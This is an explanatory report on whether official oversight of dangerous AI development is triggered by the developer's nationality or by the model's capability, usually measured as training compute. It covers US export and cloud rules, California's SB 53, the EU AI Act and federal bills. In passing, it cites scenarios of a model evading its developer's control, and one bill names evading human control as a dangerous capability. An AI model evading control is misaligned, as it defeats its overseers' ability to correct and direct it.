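# Nationality or Capability as the Trigger for Oversight of Dangerous AI Development

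## What can set off official oversight of AI development?

Official oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) development is government supervision of how AI models are trained, tested and handled. Officials may collect reports from developers, inspect them, require a licence before work begins, or ban a project. They cannot watch everyone, because training a small model takes little more than a rented computer. Every oversight law therefore needs a trigger, which is a fact about a project, person or item that brings the law's duties into force. The two competing options are the nationality of the people or companies that train or handle a model, and what the model can do, or some measurable stand-in for that.

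Lawmakers usually justify such laws by catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of disaster-scale harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, concerns foreseeable and material risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scenarios in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. According to the California Assembly analysis of the bill, the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as using it, so it includes disasters that begin in the laboratory.

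Most of these laws target frontier models, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The term has no settled definition, so a model can easily count as frontier under one definition but not another. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival definitions based on relative capability, capability combined with danger, and computing power, and also records the view that the concept is hype. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability, with no numerical threshold. SB 53 does set a threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later modifications.

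### The trigger and the duty

A trigger determines which developers are overseen, and lawmakers decide separately what they must do. The duties under SB 53, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes them, are mostly paperwork: developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. California could have required a licence or an inspection at the same threshold of computing operations.

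In June 2026 the US government used nationality as the trigger for oversight when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut both models off for all customers to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

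Officials can also intervene without announcing a trigger. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A developer in that position cannot tell beforehand whether officials will block its next model.

The more severe the duty, the more precise the trigger has to be. A crude trigger is tolerable if it only requires a developer to fill in a form, but it is hard to defend if it leads to a ban. The timing of the trigger also matters. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a law can hardly govern how a developer handles training data if the developer finds out that the law applies to it only after the model has been released.

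### The meanings of "who"

US export law has a well-developed test of citizenship. Under the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee, or any organisation not set up under US law. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, called a deemed export, even though nothing crosses a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system, and its *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American arms-export rules are stricter and, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, count every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship. An engineer who was born Iranian and later became Canadian would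 therefore count as Canadian under the ordinary rules, but as both Canadian and Iranian under the arms rules.

Lawyers infer a company's nationality from where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters and who owns it. The place of incorporation is the easiest to look up, but it is also the easiest for a company to choose, and the headquarters may be somewhere else. Ownership is harder to trace, but governments have been giving it more weight. A Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2025) extended the restrictions on firms on its Entity List, an export blacklist, to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Previously, the restrictions applied to a subsidiary only if the list named it.

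A company can be under foreign control without being foreign-owned. In a regulation on communications technology, eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions*, the Commerce Department treats a company as foreign-controlled if someone tied to a "foreign adversary" has the power to decide its important affairs, whether or not they have used it. That power can come from a dominant minority of the votes, a special share or an informal arrangement. The definition also covers anyone, anywhere, who acts at the direction of such a government, so a company can fall under it with no foreign shareholders.

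A nationality trigger is one that depends on any of these facts: citizenship, country of incorporation or headquarters, or foreign ownership or control.

A government has authority over data centres in its territory, whoever rents the machines, but it may not know who is renting them. The usual remedy is a know-your-customer check, which requires a seller to establish who the buyer is and, in stricter forms, who owns the buyer and what the purchase is for. The check only gathers information, which can support a nationality trigger by revealing the owner or a capability trigger by revealing a very large training run.

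An entity trigger depends on a developer's size, revenue or research spending, regardless of nationality. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators would have to update this kind of threshold less often, because frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do.

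### The meanings of "what"

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, or on a measurable proxy for it, regardless of who develops the model. The most direct version tests the model on tasks such as finding security flaws in software, and oversight begins if it scores above a set threshold. This test comes late because it can't be run until the model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a worse problem, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under regulation.

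Regulators can act earlier if they rely on forecasts of what a model will be able to do. Researchers have found fairly regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what kind of advance a new model will bring. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, relied on such a forecast. It covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a 2024 model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

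Such forecasts have become less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved less through a bigger initial training run than through later training and extra computation while answering. Other leading developers soon copied the method.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a proxy, meaning it is easier to measure than what it stands in for, and developers can estimate it before they start because they have to budget for it. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that stacked proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Counting compute is not trivial either, because somebody has to decide whether to include failed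 runs that engineers restart, or the computation used to produce artificial training data.

Oversight rules can also consider the type of training data, which can capture some of the risk that a compute threshold misses. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that record genes and proteins.

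Intended use is the weakest of these tests for catching a project early, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose and outsiders can rarely check a developer's account of its plans. Still, a model built only for a government agency creates different risks from one that the public can use.

### Four cases

Four imaginary projects show how far these triggers diverge.

| Case | Nationality trigger | Capability trigger | Entity trigger |
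|---|---|---|---|
| A Canadian employee at a Californian laboratory | Catches the employee's access | Catches the laboratory if its model is powerful enough | Catches the laboratory if it spends enough |
| A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, renting American servers | Catches it by ownership; may miss it by incorporation | Catches a large enough training run | Depends on whose spending counts |
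| An American start-up training a small model on virus data | Misses it | Misses it by general compute; may catch it by data type or tested ability | Misses it |
| A domestic giant training the largest model yet | Misses the company; may catch foreign staff | Catches it | Catches it |

The Canadian employee, who is on a work visa, is a foreign person. The same chapter of the US Code also defines "any person in the United States" as a United States person, so the employee is both. Showing this employee controlled technology is a deemed export to Canada, but according to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the laboratory needs a licence only if sending the same technology to Canada would need one. The deemed export rule would not apply if the employee had a green card. The June 2026 order did not distinguish between foreign countries, so it would have shut the Canadian out too. A compute trigger does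 not depend on the employee's nationality.

Whether a nationality rule covers the Singapore subsidiary depends on how the law defines nationality. A rule for companies incorporated in China would not cover it, but a rule for all foreign companies would. The Commerce Department's wider definition of control would also cover it if lawmakers applied that definition to server rental, because Washington has designated China a foreign adversary. The half-ownership rule applies if the parent is on the Entity List, is a listed military end user, or is under certain sanctions. A rule on shipping chips abroad does not apply, because the chips never leave the United States. A compute trigger would work through the data centre, provided the subsidiary's run is large enough and the data centre's operator has to report it. For an entity trigger, the law would have to say whether to combine the subsidiary's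 spending with its parent's, since the subsidiary may spend little while the parent spends billions.

A nationality trigger would not apply to the start-up if its founders, staff and investors are all American. The start-up is also far below the thresholds of $1 billion in spending and 10^26 operations. The old, lower threshold for biological data would have covered it only if its model used more than 10^23 operations. A test of what the finished model can do might catch it, if someone ran the test. A trigger based on intended use would depend on whether the founders said they were designing vaccines or viruses.

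Triggers based on compute, forecasts or spending all bring the giant company under oversight before training ends. A trigger based on demonstrated ability does so later. A trigger based on nationality doesn't cover the company at all, however powerful its model, although the rules on deemed exports may still apply to some of its engineers.

### Judging a trigger

Coverage, enforceability and legitimacy are three useful tests for comparing triggers. Coverage is how many of the dangerous projects a trigger brings under oversight, and the projects it misses are its coverage gap. Enforceability is whether officials can establish the triggering fact in time, even if the developer doesn't want them to. Bommasani and colleagues divide enforceability into when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. They cite a New York AI law that let companies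 decide for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance". Legitimacy is whether the people under a rule, and the public, have good reason to accept it. Anthropic objected to the June order on grounds of legitimacy. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set down in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

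Any trigger will miss some dangerous projects and catch some harmless ones, because danger comes in degrees and a trigger is either met or not. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold also covers models far behind the frontier, and officials with little time and even less expertise have to deal with them.

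Nationality triggers also cover some cases they shouldn't and miss some they should, because citizenship and company ownership are only proxies for risks such as a hostile government obtaining the model. Entity triggers make both errors too. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic measures of company size, which can miss a small developer such as China's DeepSeek and include a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only AI research spending, which excludes the huge firm but can still miss the small developer.

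A trigger that misses fewer of the models it should cover tends to catch more that it shouldn't, and vice versa. SB 1047's early draft covered models that passed the compute threshold *or* could be expected to perform as well as those that did, which reduced the risk of missing capable models. The final version covered only models that passed the threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train, which excluded cheaper ones. A trigger can also become outdated as technology advances. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts how US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed that speed, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls had little or no effect.

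## Which AI rules depend on the developer's nationality?

The United States appears to have written more rules of this kind than any other country, and most of them concern computing power. American officials cannot license a laboratory in Shanghai, but they can control which chips it buys and which American servers it rents. Their most detailed plan for rented servers, a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and report any who were training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

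### The cloud customer rule of 2024

The rule began as a measure against hackers. Hackers abroad were renting American servers to launch attacks, then moving to other servers before investigators could get the records. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. According to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the order directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the department to also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The 2024 proposal was meant to carry out both orders.

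*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the proposal's text. The proposal defines a provider as any US person who rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. Its definition of a foreign person is narrower than the one in the deemed export rules because it excludes anyone located in the United States. The Canadian employee in the earlier example would therefore count as a US person when renting a server while in San Francisco.

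If the customer is a company, the provider would have to find out whether the company and all its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. If they are all US persons, the provider would have no further duties. A Delaware company whose founder lives in Beijing would have to go through the full check, even though the company is a US person. The Singapore subsidiary from the earlier example would have to go through it whoever owned it, because the subsidiary is itself foreign.

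The check would resemble the one a bank makes before opening an account. The provider would collect the customer's name, address, place of incorporation, owners, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Before opening the account, it would have to use documents or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If it couldn't, its own written procedures would determine whether it refuses the customer, restricts the account or closes it. Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify their procedures to the department every year.

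All of this would apply even to a foreign customer who only wanted to host a website. The AI part is narrower and requires a report on each "covered transaction", a deal by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Such activity includes finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords, and spreading disinformation. The proposal gives no figure for "large", and Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately.

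Commerce's worked examples show how broad the term "covered transaction" is. An American company's investment in a foreign start-up, paid partly in cloud credits, is a covered transaction if the company has reason to believe that the start-up will use the credits to train such a model. An ordinary training job can also become a covered transaction partway through if the model turns out to be more capable than planned.

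The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of having knowledge of it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from wilful blindness. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, the estimated number of operations, and the planned start and finish dates. It would also describe how the customer protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and list any serious security breaches in the previous four years. The provider could go ahead with the deal without permission, and the customer could continue training.

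A foreign customer could avoid these rules by renting from a middleman abroad, so the proposal also covers foreign resellers of American cloud services. The American provider would have to ensure that each reseller ran the same identity checks. A reseller would report a covered transaction to the provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix problems with its checks, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. American officials would therefore rely on the providers to police resellers in places such as Kuala Lumpur or Dubai, where the officials could not easily inspect them.

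Commerce could also have restricted or banned foreigners' accounts for up to a year at a time if it had reasonable grounds to think that a foreign person was using American servers for cyberattacks, or that a country had a significant number of such people. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* calls these "extraordinary 'black banning' powers".

### A hybrid trigger and its domestic twin

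The duty to report AI training depends on both nationality and capability. It applies only if the customer is foreign and the model is large and potentially useful for cyberattacks. A German university training a small model would go through the identity check but would not be reported. An American company training the world's best hacking model on the same servers would not be reported either.

Executive Order 14110 had a separate rule for American developers, who had to report their own models if the models were large enough. For a foreign developer, the company that rented out the servers had to do the reporting. Both duties used much the same idea of a dangerous model.

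They also rested on different laws. For American developers, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence. For foreign customers, he relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023). The emergency powers act covers threats that come largely from abroad and mostly gives the president power over transactions in which foreigners have an interest, so the drafters could not have removed the word "foreign" and kept the same legal authority.

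Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That removed the instruction behind the cloud companies' AI reports, along with the reporting duty for domestic developers. He left in place his own Executive Order 13984, which still instructs Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Commerce does not seem to have finalized the rule. AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a weaker source, shows no final rule. If that is right, no cloud company has ever had to file one of the 15-day reports, and it is unknown whether they would have caught anything.

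Some of the rule's supporters had doubts about the AI part from the start. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, backed the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the AI monitoring until allies had agreed to complementary rules. Otherwise, a foreign developer who wants to hide a training run from Washington can rent from a company outside American law. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a more recent and much milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026. It would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce but not require them to.

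### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS applied the nationality approach to the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled exports of advanced AI chips and sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced few limits.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost nothing.
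- Everyone else faced a ceiling on each country's purchases through 2027, worth roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

The rule's restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. A cloud company based in a top-tier country could get a general authorisation to build data centres in middle-tier countries, provided that it kept no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of them. The rule also had a capability trigger, because it restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

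The middle tier was politically awkward because it included Switzerland and Poland, a NATO member. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry, partners and allies protested, and that in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule that tied licensing to the amount of computing power a buyer planned to install. The administration withdrew the draft in March 2026. BIS did not formally remove the Diffusion Rule from the regulations until November 2026, when it noted that nobody had ever enforced the rule. The protests are decent evidence that ranking friendly countries loses goodwill. There is no evidence either way on whether the tiers would have kept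 dangerous models out of the wrong hands.

### Rented chips and the Remote Access Security Act

Export controls on chips have had a large hole in them. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces it to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes a Singapore company, Megaspeed International, that supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. (The company is also under suspicion of diverting chips to China itself, which was illegal already.)

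The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access but would not itself ban anything. The House passed its version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

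The House and Senate versions of the *Remote Access Security Act* apply to different groups of foreigners. The table compares the version the House passed with the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which senators from both parties introduced a month before the House vote.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Any foreign person | The governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea; organisations located or based there, or with an ultimate parent based there; anyone subject to those governments' jurisdiction |
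| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the chip is | Outside the United States, and not where the chip is |
| What Commerce must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Dangerous capabilities named | None | Helping people make weapons of mass destruction, automated hacking, evading human control |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

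Commerce could regulate any French bank that rents American chips under the House text, but under the Senate text it could do so only if the bank had a parent in one of the four countries or some other tie to them. The Senate text is also closer to a hybrid of nationality and capability, because it connects the risk to what the user is training. However, its list of capabilities is only illustrative, and "has demonstrated" is an odd standard because the worst risks may come from models that nobody has trained yet. A regulator who has to wait for a demonstration may act too late to prevent the harm.

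Neither version is law. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in November 2026 Tang reported only that it had passed the House.

By then the administration had acted without it, through an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule depends on where the customer renting the chips has its headquarters. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter that knows a data centre will supply significant computing power to certain companies needs a licence to send it advanced chips. The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers. Those that were already serving them have 90 days to get one.

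Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At typical efficiency, that many H100s would need around ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which SB 53, the Californian law, begins to apply. A Chinese customer therefore comes under control with far less computing power than a developer would realistically need to come under SB 53.

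The November rule is also a hybrid. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks smuggling is likelier, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if exporters meet certain reporting requirements. An American parent can therefore free a company from control under the same rule that controls companies because they have a Chinese parent.

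If the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm rented a large cluster in Malaysia, the rule would apply because its parent is Chinese. The rule does not appear to apply if the subsidiary rents the same chips in Virginia. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have required only a report in that case.

### The drafters' reasons

The case for these rules starts from what a hostile government would do with a powerful model. BIS justifies the November rule by citing the risk that companies in "countries of concern" will train models that support military and intelligence work, such as designing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. On this view, the danger depends partly on who holds the model. BIS would worry less about an identical model held by an American company, because the US government is not planning to use it against the United States.

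Some rules single out Chinese AI companies because their government can give them orders, even though most are ordinary businesses and many have no wish to harm anyone. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The same concern explains why drafters look at a company's ultimate parent, and why the Senate bill extends to anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of the four governments. That phrase could be broad enough to cover a Chinese citizen working for a French company in Paris, who is arguably still subject to some Chinese laws.

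The cloud customer rule was based more on a practical point about law enforcement. If an American misuses a server, prosecutors can demand records, search an office and make an arrest. They can do little of this to someone in another country, so the cloud company may be the only party within their reach with information about the misuse. The proposed rule reflects this problem, since it would have required Commerce to consider whether a country had an evidence-sharing treaty with the United States when deciding whether to restrict that country's access.

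These reasons support different rules. Hostile intent and state control are reasons to single out a few countries, as the Senate bill and the November rule do, but not to check people from countries like Canada. The difficulty of reaching people abroad is a reason to cover all foreigners, as the 2024 proposal and the House bill do, but it only justifies identifying them and keeping records, not turning them away. The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models fits neither argument well, since it shut out people of every foreign nationality, including employees in California whom American courts could easily reach.

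Some supporters also want to keep America ahead in AI, an aim that has little to do with dangerous models. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the November rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". That would be a reason to deny chips to Chinese companies even if every model they trained were harmless, so it doesn't help in deciding which projects are dangerous enough to watch.

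### China, Europe and Britain

China does not appear to have an equivalent of the American cloud rules. Its main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies to services offered to the public in China, wherever the provider is from. It excludes models that developers keep for research or internal use. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Nationality plays a minor role. Foreign investors in generative AI must comply with China's separate foreign-investment laws, and regulators can have foreign services blocked if those services break the rules. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers transfers of controlled items to foreign organisations and individuals, much like the American rule on deemed exports, but it isn't specific to AI.

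The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Companies from outside the Union must also appoint a representative inside it, though some open-source models are exempt. The representative answers questions about a developer who is otherwise out of reach, a role the American proposal would have given to the developer's cloud company. This requirement only works on companies that want to sell in Europe, and a laboratory that trains a model in secret has no reason to appoint anybody.

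Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they take a large stake in a company doing certain kinds of AI work. The requirement applies to both British and foreign buyers, whereas most governments' rules for such purchases depend on the buyer's nationality.

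## Which AI rules depend on what is trained?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that put developers who train large models under oversight, wherever the developers come from. These laws measure size mainly by training compute, and bills in Congress would extend the approach to the whole United States.

### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, using a short formula:

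C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula suits language models of the usual design and leaves out some smaller computations. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N counts only the parameters used.

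Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Europe's rules for the most powerful models apply at 10^25 training operations, while the usual American threshold is 10^26. A model trained with an amount between the two is therefore covered by the European rules but not by American rules that use the higher threshold.

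Now suppose the developer spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success. The total rises to 1.12 × 10^26. A law that counted only the initial run would still exempt the model, but SB 53 covers it because later training counts toward the total. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also counts later training.

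Later training takes up an unusually large share of compute in this example by 2025 standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that it then accounted for 10 to 20% of a leading model's training compute. At 20%, the total would be 9 × 10^25 and the counting rule would make no difference. But many observers expected the share to grow, in which case the rule would make a difference for more models.

It also matters who does the later training. Suppose one company publishes the weights of the 7.2 × 10^25 model and another downloads them and does the reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act adds the compute of the original run to that of any substantial modification a developer makes to an earlier model. On a literal reading, the second company has trained a frontier model and the first has not, although the second used little more than a third of the total compute. A start-up that lightly adjusted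 a model already above 10^26 might also count as a frontier developer. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, by contrast, generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. That would include the second company, whose reinforcement learning used 56%, but not the start-up.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

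The 10^26 figure entered American policy through Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order required companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, who held the models' weights, how the companies protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests.

The order defined these models by their ability to do tasks that seriously threatened security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and either perform well at such tasks or be easy to modify so that it did. Officials had no agreed way to test for this ability, so the order used compute thresholds, including the lower one for biological data, until the Commerce Department could write better ones.

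Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, if its machines had fast enough connections. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, though real training runs are slower. Officials could therefore learn about the equipment for a large run before anyone started one.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly. The proposal covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law, and anyone located in the United States. The duty therefore combined a capability trigger with a form of nationality trigger, this time for Americans. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

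### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", mainly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is that capable. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

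The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under the Act, it should consider other criteria, including the model's number of parameters, the quality and size of its training data, its test results, its autonomy, and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Act has no revenue test for systemic risk, so a company with no sales can come under the strictest duties.

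The EU's AI Act also counts more kinds of computation than the FRONTIER Act's definition mentions. Its introductory text includes all computation used to improve a model before release, such as generating artificial training data. The same model could therefore have different computation totals under the two acts.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the EU AI Act applies only to models on the European market, so it would not cover a model that a company trains and offers only in another jurisdiction, such as China.

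### Three American states

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. These "frontier developers" must publish a report when they release the model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, are "large" frontier developers, and must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of risks from using models internally.

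According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally required a training run to cost at least $100 million and to meet a compute threshold similar to California's. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Removing the cost test widened the law to include cheaper runs, but dropping distilled models narrowed it. A distilled model can acquire much of a larger model's ability with far less compute.

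Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the Illinois AI Safety Act as based on the other two laws, with mandatory third-party audits added. The Illinois law also appears to keep the revenue test for its upper tier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, adds a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers" to the approach of all three states.

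None of the three laws seems to distinguish American developers from foreign ones. A Chinese company that trained a large enough model and offered it in California would have the same duties as OpenAI.

The threshold will need to be kept up to date. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) notes that California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions are still appropriate.

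### The federal bills of 2026

Three members or groups of members of Congress have proposed competing bills on frontier AI. The first was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Compute determines which developers the bill covers, and revenue and AI spending determine their duties. The duties in this table come partly from *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill.

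| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Above 10^26 | No test | No test | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above 10^26 | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| Very large | Above 10^26 | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessments by a licensed outside organisation |

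A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier and face no audit, no matter how capable its model was. SB 53's revenue test would also keep it out of California's upper tier. That seems a poor result, since outsiders may know least about the work of a company with no customers.

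The bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliates, so the Singapore subsidiary from the earlier example would probably have to count its Chinese parent's revenue and spending along with its own. It then could not stay in a lower tier by keeping its own figures low.

Under the July text, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill requires them to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when setting the compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

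The FRONTIER Act can apply to foreign developers that trade with the United States. It covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. The bill would cover a Chinese developer that sold Americans access to a large enough model, but probably not one that trained the same model in China and offered it only there.

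Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three proposals and says it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

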